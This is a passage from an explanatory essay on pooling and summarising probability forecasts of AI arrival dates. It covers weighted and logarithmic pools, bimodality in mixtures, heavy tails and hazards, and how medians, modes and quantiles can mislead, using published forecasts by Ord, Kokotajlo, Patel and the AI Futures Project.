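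The main weakness of a weighted average is that it can be too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts themselves are. (A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.) This is because the average ignores how the forecasters' evidence adds up. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence each put it at 80%. Each forecaster's evidence favours the event by 4 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which implies a probability of about 94% rather than the average of 80%.

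The logarithmic pool doesn't fix this, because its weights sum to one, so it also gives 80%. To get 94%, we would have to count each forecaster's evidence in full and their shared starting point only once. Counting the evidence this way is rarely justified for AI timelines, because the forecasters read the same papers and often each other's forecasts.

If all the forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence favours each date, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the updating happens before or after pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986) discuss this property in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a review of the field. The property makes the logarithmic pool reasonable for forecasters who use the same model and differ modestly in their estimates, provided nobody has ruled out a date that others take seriously.

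Averaging quantiles suits forecasters with similar models. If ten colleagues use the same model but give slightly different dates because their estimates of one input are noisy, averaging the dates cancels some of the noise, while averaging their probabilities (the linear pool) adds it to the spread. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested both methods on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, and averaging quantiles did better. But those economists were forecasting familiar quantities a short time ahead, with plenty of past results to learn from, so the test has little bearing on two people who disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI.

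Quantile averaging also depends on whether time is measured in years or log years. In the two-lognormal example, averaging the medians in years gives 9.5 years, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 7.7. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer on either scale.

The linear pool is the best default for AI timelines because forecasters usually disagree about which model is right and nobody has a long record of calibrated forecasts. The wider distribution it produces is appropriate if the individual forecasts are overconfident.

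### Ord's three forecasters

Ord's suggestion in the Forethought essay concerns three real forecasts. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Ord points out that their distributions have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a lot despite very different medians.

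Ord's argument for a broad distribution fits the linear pool well. Informed people with different kinds of expertise disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates must believe the others are very unlikely to understand the question better. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is right should give each some weight and keep all three ranges of dates.

The forecasters' medians were roughly 4, 13 and 40 years. A simple way to reproduce Ord's description is to mix three equally weighted lognormals with those medians. Each has an assumed sigma of 1, chosen to make it broad.

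| Rule | Median | Within 5 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities | 12.8 years | 26% | 21% |
| Multiply densities | 12.8 years | 17% | 13% |
| Average quantiles | 19.0 years | 9% | 23% |

The linear and logarithmic pools differ less here than in the earlier example because the three forecasts overlap so much. Quantile averaging now gives the latest median, since Erdil's median of 40 years contributes more to an average of dates than the other two combined.

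The 2023 forecasts are too old to use directly. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later and Erdil's earlier, so a mixture of updated forecasts would have contained less disagreement. The result also depends on which forecasters Ord chose. Adding a fourth who agreed with Kokotajlo would raise the linear pool's chance of arrival within five years from 26% to 34%, even if that person had no new evidence. The fairness of equal weights therefore depends on who is included, and anyone who adds several people from the same research group to a mixture should consider making them share one weight.

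## Checking for two peaks or a long tail

When a forecast mixes realistic scenarios with and without a disruption, the dates in the two branches usually overlap so much that the combined density has one peak and a long right tail. People often expect the disruption branch to make the forecast bimodal, meaning that its density has two peaks with a trough between them, because the years in between seem unlikely if AI arrives soon when nothing goes wrong and much later when something does.

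### The rule for bell curves

The simplest case is an equal mixture of two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, which has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) traces this rule to a 1904 result by Helguerro and gives a short proof. A bell curve bends downwards, like a hilltop, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards, like a valley, beyond that. The mixture is symmetrical, so it is level at the midpoint between the means. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards there, which makes the midpoint a trough. If they are closer, both bend downwards and the midpoint is the only peak.

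The combined heights of men and women fail this test, although textbooks often use them to illustrate bimodality. In the US data that Schilling and colleagues used, young men average 69.3 inches and young women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.75. The gap of 5.2 inches is less than two standard deviations, and the combined distribution has one peak. When the gap is just large enough to produce two peaks, the trough between them is shallow. In an equal mixture, the trough is 36% below the peaks only once the gap reaches about three standard deviations.

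Disruption branches usually have less weight than the baseline, which makes a second peak less likely. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) shows that two normal curves of equal spread produce two peaks only if the gap between them exceeds two standard deviations and their weights are not too unequal. At a gap of three standard deviations, the smaller weight must be at least about 20%, according to *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023). By Ray and Lindsay's formula, a branch with a 10% weight needs a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations. Similar conditions on separation and weight apply to the inverse Gaussian, a skewed distribution that *A multifactor regime-switching model for inter-trade durations in the limit order market* (2019) uses for the waiting time between trades.

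Counting the peaks in a forecast doesn't show how many branches it has. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) includes a mixture of three components with one peak and a mixture of five components with three peaks.

### The running example in calendar years

The running example's density has only one peak, of 0.136 per year at 3.1 years, although the branch medians of 4 and 15 years look far enough apart for two. The density falls to 0.034 by year 8 and 0.027 by year 10, then declines much more slowly to 0.023 by year 14. The curve therefore has a shoulder, where it flattens but never turns upwards. In successive three-year periods starting at year 5, the chances of arrival are 16%, 9%, 7% and 6%.

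The rule for bell curves would give the wrong answer here. The baseline and disruption branches have means of 4.5 and 16.2 years and standard deviations of 2.4 and 6.8 years. Bell curves with those values and the same weights would have two peaks, but the lognormal mixture has only one. Lognormals are skewed, so the disruption branch peaks at 12.8 years, well before its mean, while the baseline's tail is still falling fast enough to cancel the disruption branch's rise. Plotting the actual density is safer than applying the rule to skewed branches.

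Narrowing the disruption branch while keeping its median at 15 years eventually produces a second peak. The last column shows how far the trough is below that peak.

| Disruption sigma | Middle two-thirds of dates | Trough | Second peak | Depth of trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.1 to 22.4 years | None | None | – |
| 0.35 | 10.6 to 21.3 years | 10.2 years | 12.0 years | 2% |
| 0.30 | 11.1 to 20.2 years | 9.4 years | 13.2 years | 18% |
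| 0.20 | 12.3 to 18.3 years | 9.5 years | 14.3 years | 62% |

At a sigma of 0.35, there is a second peak, but it is too slight to notice on a graph. At 0.2, it is obvious, though still less than a third as high as the first. The second peak is clear only if the late branch's range of dates is narrow compared with its distance from the baseline.

Few disruptions justify such a narrow range. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a war will happen in two years or ten, how long it will last, or how quickly research will recover should give the war branch a wide range. A moratorium with a fixed expiry date is more likely to justify a narrow one, if companies can resume work immediately when it ends.

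A simulation can also produce a second peak by accident. If every run in the disruption branch adds exactly 15 years to the running example's baseline, the density has a second peak at year 18, half as high as the first, and is close to zero around year 15. Drawing a random delay for each run would fill in some of that trough.

Histograms of small samples can mislead too. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students standing in columns by height. The columns form two peaks, but all the students were men, so the peaks can't come from mixing men and women. In other classes, too many students reported being exactly six feet tall. Forecasters who favour round years such as 2030 and 2050 could create false peaks in the same way.

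### The same forecast on a logarithmic axis

Some graphs of AI timelines use a logarithmic time axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 2 to 4 years is as wide as the step from 10 to 20. The density then measures probability per unit of log time instead of per year. If f(t) is the density per year at t years from now, the density on the log axis is t × f(t), which raises late dates relative to early ones and changes the curve's shape.

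On this axis, the running example does have two peaks. Its lognormal branches become bell curves with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, centred at ln 4 and ln 15, which are 1.32 apart. Schilling and colleagues tabulate how far apart the centres must be to produce two peaks when the branches have unequal weights and spreads. For this mixture, the required gap is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.2, which is less than 1.32. The peaks are at about 4 and 14 years, and the trough, at about 9 years, is 17% below the later peak.

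Both graphs give the same chance of arrival between any two dates, so saying that a forecast has two peaks means little without specifying the axis. The calendar axis is the relevant one for a planner with an annual budget, and on it year 14 is less likely than year 9.

### Skewed is not the same as heavy-tailed

A distribution is skewed if one side stretches further than the other. It is heavy-tailed if its survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that e^(rt) × S(t) grows without limit for every positive rate r.

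An exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, is strongly skewed but not heavy-tailed, whereas a lognormal is both. The running example's baseline is lognormal, so it is heavy-tailed, but it gives less than 0.1% probability to arrival after year 20. The term "heavy-tailed" describes how the tail shrinks, but planners mostly care how much probability the tail contains.

Adding a disruption branch can put far more probability in late years without making the tail heavier in the technical sense. The survival function of a mixture is a weighted average of the branches' survival functions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With a finite number of branches, the mixture's tail is therefore no heavier than that of its heaviest-tailed branch. If every branch is exponential, the mixture's tail eventually decays at the rate of the slowest-decaying branch.

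A never branch, in which the event does not happen, makes the survival function level off above zero, whereas a heavy tail of actual arrivals still lets it fall towards zero.

### How an unknown rate creates a heavy tail

Mixing over a continuous range of possibilities can create a heavy tail even when no single possibility has one. Suppose the milestone has a constant hazard rate r, so the chance that it has not arrived by t is e^(−rt). The forecaster doesn't know r and describes it with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with density:

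b^a × r^(a−1) × e^(−br) / Γ(a)

Here a and b are positive numbers that set the curve's shape and scale, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean rate is a/b. The overall survival function averages e^(−rt) over all possible rates:

S(t) = (b^a / Γ(a)) × ∫ r^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)r) dr

The integral runs from zero to infinity. It has the same form as the one that defines the gamma distribution's constant, with b + t in place of b, so it equals Γ(a) / (b + t)^a. Therefore:

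S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a

S(t) falls as a power of t, more slowly than any exponential. With a = 1 and b = 10, S(t) is 10 / (10 + t), and the median is 10 years. The table compares this forecast with one that has the same median but a known rate of 6.9% a year.

| Years without arrival | Rate unknown | Rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 0.2% |

The mean wait is the area under the survival function. It is 14.4 years with the known rate but infinite with the unknown rate, because the area under the unknown-rate curve grows without limit as t increases, even though the milestone is certain to arrive eventually.

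The tail is heavy only if rates very close to zero are possible. If the forecaster is sure that the rate is at least 1% a year, S(t) can't exceed e^(−0.01t), and the tail is no longer heavy. A simulation that uses a short list of possible rates is limited in the same way by the lowest rate on the list. Someone who builds a model this way should ask whether they find rates of one in a thousand per year plausible, because those rates produce most of the distant arrivals.

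### Why the hazard falls as time passes

Dividing the density by the survival function gives a hazard of a / (b + t). With a = 1 and b = 10, the hazard starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% after ten years without the milestone. It falls even though the true rate is constant, because the wait is evidence that the rate was low all along.

The same thing happens with a finite number of branches. The mixture's hazard is the average of the branches' hazards, weighted by each branch's share of the futures in which the milestone has not yet arrived. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) uses this formula. Suppose a fast branch has a 60% weight and a constant hazard of 20% a year, and a slow branch has a 40% weight and a constant hazard of 2% a year. The overall hazard starts at 12.8%. After ten years, the fast branch makes up a fifth of the remaining futures, and the overall hazard is 5.6%.

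In the running example, the hazard peaks at about 17% a year just before year 4 and falls to 7% by year 10. It then rises to 8% at year 15, when many arrivals in the disruption branch are due, and drops to 2% by year 30. So the hazard has two peaks, although the calendar density has only one. A forecaster who expects AI to become more likely again after a lull may be right about the hazard even if their forecast has only one peak.

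Tom Davidson's AGI forecast for Open Philanthropy is a published relative of the model with an unknown rate. It treats AI research as a series of trials, such as years of work. The forecaster chooses when the trials start, what counts as a trial, the chance p of success on the first one, and a number v of "virtual successes", which controls how slowly failures reduce that chance. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

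v / (v/p + n)

With v = 1 and p = 1/10, this is 1 / (10 + n), the same pattern as the hazard above. The method is a useful starting point when there is little other evidence, but it is a weak guide now because it treats a year of rapid progress without AGI the same as a year with no progress.

### The shape of published forecasts

Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts all have an early peak and a long right tail. In his Forethought essay, Ord finds much the same shape in the Metaculus community's forecast for AGI and in an illustrative curve by Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It also has this shape, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

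These forecasts are wide as well as skewed. In a set that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval covers at least 50 years.

The similarity is weak evidence against two peaks. Ord shows the Epoch AI collection as cumulative curves, where a second peak would appear only as a second steep stretch. Pooling many people's forecasts can also smooth out peaks. Some forecasts, such as the AI Impacts survey's, assume that the disruptions that might create a second peak won't happen.

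The quantiles do show that the tails are long. In a lognormal, the ratio of p90 to the median equals the ratio of the median to p10. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had a p10 of about 1 year and a median of 4, so a lognormal would have a p90 of 16 years, but his was about 25. Ord's p10 of 3 years and median of 12 would imply a p90 of 48 years, but his was 100. Either a late branch or uncertainty about a rate could cause this, and three quantiles aren't enough to tell which.

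In online discussions of AI timelines, some people argue that the distribution of AGI arrival dates should have more than one peak. They reason that either current deep-learning methods will lead to AGI within a couple of decades, or progress will stall until there is a major scientific breakthrough. This reasoning supports an early peak but not a late one, since the breakthrough could come in almost any year. A second peak would require a particular later technology, such as whole-brain simulation, to become ready at a fairly predictable time.

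Sceptics even doubt that the probability falls sharply after the first peak, because money and computing power take varying lengths of time to have an effect, and a new idea may take years to implement and lead to further ideas. If deep learning is going to work, it could easily work a few years later than expected. This is a good argument for a gradual decline, which is compatible with a long tail.

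### "This decade or bust"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case for an early peak in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel wrote that AGI timelines are "very lognormal" and that it was "either this decade or bust", adding that "bust" meant a lower probability per year. The compute used to train leading AI systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and Patel expected limits on chips, electricity and spending to prevent that from continuing after 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and because researchers would be running out of easy improvements, Patel concluded that the yearly probability of AGI "craters".

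Patel did not think AGI was likely before 2030. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. He thought current systems lacked this ability and saw no obvious way to add it.

The claim that the yearly probability drops sharply could refer to the density, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, or to the hazard, which is that chance if AGI hasn't arrived already. Take a lognormal starting in mid-2025 with a median of seven years and an assumed sigma of 1. Its density falls from about 8% a year in 2030 to 2% in 2040, mostly because AGI has already arrived in many of the possible futures. Its hazard falls only from 12% to 9%. A lognormal's hazard rises to a peak and then declines, but the decline can be slow. In *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which models how long stored facts stay current, the lognormal's hazard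 is declining for most of the observed range.

Patel's argument about compute concerns the hazard, because it is about how hard progress will be in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The hazard would fall sharply only if the forecast were something like a mixture, in which deep learning either succeeds while compute is growing quickly or turns out to need much longer. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow but not to stop suddenly, which suggests a more gradual fall.

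By November 2026 Patel had shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

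Much of the change came from AI's success in mathematics. Patel accepts that AIs have done best on well-defined problems and have shown little ability to invent new fields. He argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that train better models, and they don't need a theory of why those methods work. He also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

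This weakens the part of the 2025 argument about the 2030s. If AIs do most of the research, algorithms could improve faster even as compute growth slows, so the hazard needn't fall in 2030. However, experiments would still need compute. And if 2030 passes without AIs that match top researchers, that would be evidence for a slower branch, which should itself lower the hazard.

Ege Erdil's recent forecast also combines a substantial early chance with a long tail. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. If such an explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards, his probability of full automation averages roughly 10% a year until 2029 and under 3% a year from then until 2040. Those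 averages are consistent with a single early peak, but they don't rule out a smaller second peak in the 2030s. Detecting one would require more quantiles from his forecast.

As baseline forecasts move earlier, a second peak becomes easier to produce. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues use several simple extrapolations that put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also call for a pause or a substantial slowing of AI development. Halving the running example's baseline median to 2 years is alone enough to create a second peak, at about 13 years, that is more than twice as high as the trough before it. A forecaster who expects either AGI very soon or a long pause may therefore have a bimodal forecast, even if they are fairly uncertain about when the pause would end.

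## Choosing which numbers to report

A forecast with an early peak and a long tail is hard to reduce to a single date, even without a second peak. But most people hear only a single date, usually the mean, median or mode. In a mixture of scenarios, these can be years apart, and each leaves out information about the individual scenarios.

### The mean

The running example has an infinite mean because a tenth of its probability is on "never". Replacing "never" with a distant date makes the mean finite but doesn't work well, because the result depends on the date chosen. The mean is 17.6 years if "never" counts as 100 years, and 107.6 years if it counts as 1,000.

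The alternative, averaging only the futures in which the milestone arrives, gives 8.4 years. This average is typical of neither branch, since about 93% of arrivals in the baseline branch come earlier and about 93% of those in the disruption branch come later. The milestone has only a 6% chance of arriving within a year of 8.4 years, compared with 25% for a two-year period around the density's peak.

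This conditional mean can also make AI look closer when the forecaster has become more pessimistic about it arriving. If the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of weight from the disruption branch to "never", the mean falls from 8.4 years to 6.2, because the calculation drops many of the late arrivals and excludes the futures that replaced them.

The mean is still the right summary for some budgets. Suppose a government will pay for a monitoring team until the milestone arrives or 20 years pass, whichever comes first. The expected cost depends on how long the team will work on average, with "never" counting as 20 years. This average, which medical statisticians call a restricted mean, is 9.2 years in the running example. If the government budgeted for the median of 6.4 years, it would set aside about 30% too little on average.

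### Three medians from one forecast

The median has three advantages. It exists as long as the probability that the event never happens is below 50%, it is the same date whether calculated in years or log years, and extreme dates hardly affect it. If the median of the disruption branch moved from 15 years to 50, the mean given arrival would rise from 8.4 years to 21.1, but the overall median would rise only from 6.4 to 6.5.

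"The median" can refer to several dates. In the running example, the overall median is 6.4 years, the median assuming the milestone eventually arrives is 5.6 years, and the median in the baseline branch is 4 years. Someone could honestly report any of the three, and a reader who compared one forecaster's 4 with another's 6.4 might think they disagreed even if their forecasts were identical. Similarly, the LEAP panel's median for AGI was 2050 under its condition and about 2057 overall.

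The overall median is also very sensitive to the weights. The table shows how it changes as weight moves between the baseline and disruption branches, with "never" fixed at 10%.

| Baseline weight | Disruption weight | Median | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.3 years | 47% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.4 years | 40% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.6 years | 34% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 11.0 years | 27% | 46% |
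| 0.3 | 0.6 | 12.7 years | 20% | 38% |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the baseline to the disruption branch delays the median from 6.4 years to 11.0 and lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 40% to 27%. The fall in probability is substantial, but much less dramatic than the delay of nearly five years in the median.

The reason is that few arrivals happen between the two branches' busiest periods, so the median has to move a long way to make up for a small loss of probability. If a small amount of weight δ moves from baseline to disruption, the median m moves later by approximately:

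δ × (F₁(m) − F₂(m)) / f(m)

The density f(m) is in the denominator, so the median moves furthest when arrivals near it are least likely. At the running example's weights, each point of weight delays the median by about two months. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, each point delays it by just over three months. Each point lowers the chance of arrival within five years by two-thirds of a percentage point, whatever the starting weights.

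Kokotajlo's early forecasts show how large this effect can be. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance of HLMI by the same year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, infers medians of very roughly 2070 and 2050 from these answers. The 10-point difference in his stated probabilities corresponds to a 20-year difference in the inferred medians, though the two questions weren't identical and the medians are guesses about a part of the distribution he hadn't described.

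### The mode

The running example's density peaks at 3.1 years, but the chance of arrival by then is less than one in five. The mode marks the peak of the fast baseline branch and contains almost no other information. As weight moves from baseline to disruption, the mode stays at about 3.1 years until the baseline's weight falls to about 22%, then jumps to nearly 13 years. Just before the jump, the mode is still the baseline's most likely year, even though the disruption branch is three times as likely as the baseline.

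The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. On a logarithmic axis, the running example's highest peak is at about 4 years. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI, the most likely year was 2028, during the current US presidential term. But the most likely term was the next one, at 35% against 28% for the current one, partly because the current term had less than three years left.

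### AI 2027 and the newspapers

The year in *AI 2027* began as a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in January 2024. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027. By February 2025 it had moved to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. The scenario was nearly finished, and moving its events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting for little benefit. When it was published in April 2025, 2027 was therefore the team's most likely year but no longer Kokotajlo's median. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

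The team didn't hide this. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But a year in a title is much more memorable than one in a subtitle or footnote.

The confusion became public after the group released a new model in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and others ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that several articles compared the mode of its old forecast with the new model's output at median parameters, or with Kokotajlo's new median. Some also implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's parameters.

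The choice of summary greatly affects the size of the delay. The table uses the group's convention that a median given only as a year means the middle of that year.

| Comparison for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mode with Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Team's mode with Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

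The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But the newspapers mistakenly treated 2027 as the old central estimate, which added about a year to Kokotajlo's change and made the original scenario look like a failed prediction almost two years before its date. The Independent even quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

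The forecasters are partly to blame, and they accept that they hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode prominently. Publishing both from the start would have made the correct comparison easy. Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), only three months after the new model's release. Readers who had concluded that AI was delayed, which was already too simple, then had to reverse that conclusion.

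The group's own headlines can still mislead. The title of the November update includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text Lifland and colleagues only call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely, and they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of one in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If "likely" means about 60% and Mowshowitz means 40%, one median falls in 2027 and the other falls later, so a headline about medians would make a moderate disagreement look like a flat contradiction.

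### Running a model at its median parameters

The newspapers' comparison had another problem. An "arrival date with median parameters" is the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median arrival date across the model's simulations, in which the inputs vary from run to run.

Suppose the milestone requires three consecutive steps, each with an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so a single run with every step set to its median gives three years. But all three steps take one year in only 22% of simulations (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). In another 43%, exactly one step takes five years, for a total of seven. The median of the simulations is therefore seven years, more than twice the result of the single run.

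The single run tends to come out too early because nothing in it takes unusually long, while in a long project something usually does. It would tend to come out too late if an unusually fast step could save more time than an unusually slow one could lose.

Mixtures have a more basic problem, because a single run can follow only one branch. In the running example, "no disruption" has a 60% chance, so a run with every input at its most ordinary value follows the baseline and gives 4 years. The full simulation gives 6.4 years. A website that labels the 4-year figure the model's median in effect leaves out the possibility of disruption.

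Sometimes the difference is small. One of the simple methods in the November update extrapolates the AIs' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing which research to do. With it, Lifland and colleagues get a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they account for uncertainty in the parameters. Two months is minor for most purposes, but readers can't know the gap is that small unless the forecasters publish both dates.

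### The August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder

The spread of a forecast can matter far more than its median. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three dates for each forecaster, all conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | p10 | Median | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
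| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' p10s are within five months of each other, their medians are 26 months apart, and their p90s are 40 years apart. They mostly agree about the near future, but someone who saw only the medians would miss how much they disagree about the long run. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take at least another 40 years after that.

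Wars and regulation can't explain these p90s, because the condition excludes both. The p90s mostly reflect how much each forecaster trusted the model, which Kokotajlo followed much more closely than Lifland did.

Omitting the disruption branch affects the p90 even more than the median. Suppose a reader thinks the condition has an 80% chance of holding and that disruptions can only delay AI. Kokotajlo's 90% chance by April 2030 then becomes an overall chance of between 72% and 90%. If the overall chance is close to 72%, the overall p90 could be decades later or might not exist.

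The November update has made the later medians obsolete, because all the forecasters now expect the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. The August numbers are still a good example of why a set of forecasts should be reported with more than their medians.

### What people hear in "four years"

In a Forethought essay, Ord argues against using any single number for a distribution this broad. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median for TED-AI was about four years away, which Ord thinks nearly everyone would take to mean roughly three to five years, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from one year to more than 25. Ord suspects that most people treat a named year as the date when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may expect them to read it as a median.

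Reading the median of a mixture as the center of a narrow range is a serious error. In the running example, the milestone has only an 11% chance of arriving within a year of the 6.4-year median.

Ord prefers to split Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, grouping all terms after the first three into a final 24%. Policymakers already think in these periods, and they can see at once that no single term has a majority of the probability. The 24% is less useful because it combines an arrival in 2038 with one in 2080. It also has to include any probability of no arrival at all, which a forecaster should list separately.

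Single numbers can create disagreements as well as hide them. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Ord points out that both can be right, as they are on his own distribution. The first is concerned about an outcome that is important even if it isn't the most likely, while the second is comparing probabilities. In the running example, a 40% chance of reaching the milestone within five years is enough to justify urgent preparation, but leaves a 60% chance that it takes longer or never comes.

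### When the median is the worst date to plan for

Suppose a foundation uses the forecast from the running example and can pay for one of three projects to help a government prepare for the milestone. The first is quick and would be ready in year 2, but it depends on details of today's AI systems and would be out of date by year 6. The second is timed for the median and would be ready in year 5 and out of date by year 9. The third would train new specialists, which takes ten years, but their skills would stay useful after that.

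| Project | Useful if the milestone arrives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | Between years 2 and 6 | 43% |
| Timed for the median | Between years 5 and 9 | 19% |
| Specialist training | After year 10 | 27% |

The project timed for the median is the least likely to be useful. Centring its four years exactly on 6.4 would raise its chance, but it would still be below 24% and the lowest. If the foundation could afford two projects, the quick one and the training programme would together cover 70% of the probability. The quick one and the median one would cover only 55%, because their periods overlap.

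This result assumes that the projects cost the same and do equal good if they are useful. If the specialists would do only half as much good as the other projects, training them would become the worst choice. To make that comparison, the foundation needs the probabilities for each period, not just the median.

Ord had to decide whether there was still time to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. For a while he thought there wasn't, but he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would probably be in time. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to the much shorter forecasts of November 2026. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

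A planner who simply has to be ready in time should choose a date by comparing the costs of being early and late. Suppose each year of being late costs k times as much as each year of being ready too soon. Postponing the readiness date by a short time adds lateness in the futures where the milestone has already arrived, which have probability F(t). It saves waiting in the others, which have probability 1 − F(t). The two effects balance when k × F(t) = 1 − F(t), or:

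F(t) = 1 / (1 + k)

The median is the best date only if k is 1. If being late is four times as bad as being early, the planner should aim for p20, which is 3.2 years in the running example. This rule uses only one point on the curve because it assumes that losses rise steadily with time. If being late is catastrophic right away, the best date could be earlier still.

### What to publish

A useful forecast includes a definition of the milestone, the date it was made and the conditions it assumes. It should also make clear whether the numbers are a model's output or a forecaster's own view, because the two can differ in either direction. In January 2026, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

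After that, a small table can contain nearly everything a reader needs. This table covers the running example, which has no conditions because its branches cover every future.

| | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| p10 | 2.1 years | 9.0 years | – | 2.5 years |
| Median | 4.0 years | 15.0 years | – | 6.4 years |
| p90 | 7.6 years | 25.0 years | – | None |
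| Within 5 years | 67% | 0.3% | 0% | 40% |
| Within 10 years | 97% | 16% | 0% | 63% |
| Within 20 years | 99.9% | 76% | 0% | 83% |

The separate columns let readers replace the weights with their own, which they couldn't do with only the last column. Someone who thinks disruption has a 50% chance and the baseline 40% can calculate the new five-year probability as 0.4 × 67% + 0.5 × 0.3%, or 27%. The weight on "never" needs a column even when it is small, and if "never" means "not by 2100", the column should be labeled that way.

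The table lists the overall p90 as "none" because a blank would look like an oversight. The forecaster can add a lower quantile that exists, such as the p75 of 15.1 years.

Quantiles and probabilities by fixed dates partly duplicate each other, but both are worth publishing. Probabilities by fixed dates are easier to compare between forecasts and can be combined directly using the weights. Quantiles show where the distribution is if the fixed dates are badly placed, as "within 20 years" would be for Kokotajlo's August forecast. The AI Impacts survey found that people give noticeably different answers to the two kinds of question, so answering both is a good way for forecasters to check their own consistency.

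A few numbers can describe a curve well. Besides the three dates in the August table, the AI Futures Project gives Halstead's probabilities of Automated Coder by January 2030 (60%) and January 2035 (80%). The five points imply that the cumulative probability rises by an average of 20 percentage points a year in 2027 and 2028, 10 in 2029, 4 a year from 2030 to 2034, and about 0.7 a year from then until 2050. A reader can see the early concentration and the long tail without the model.

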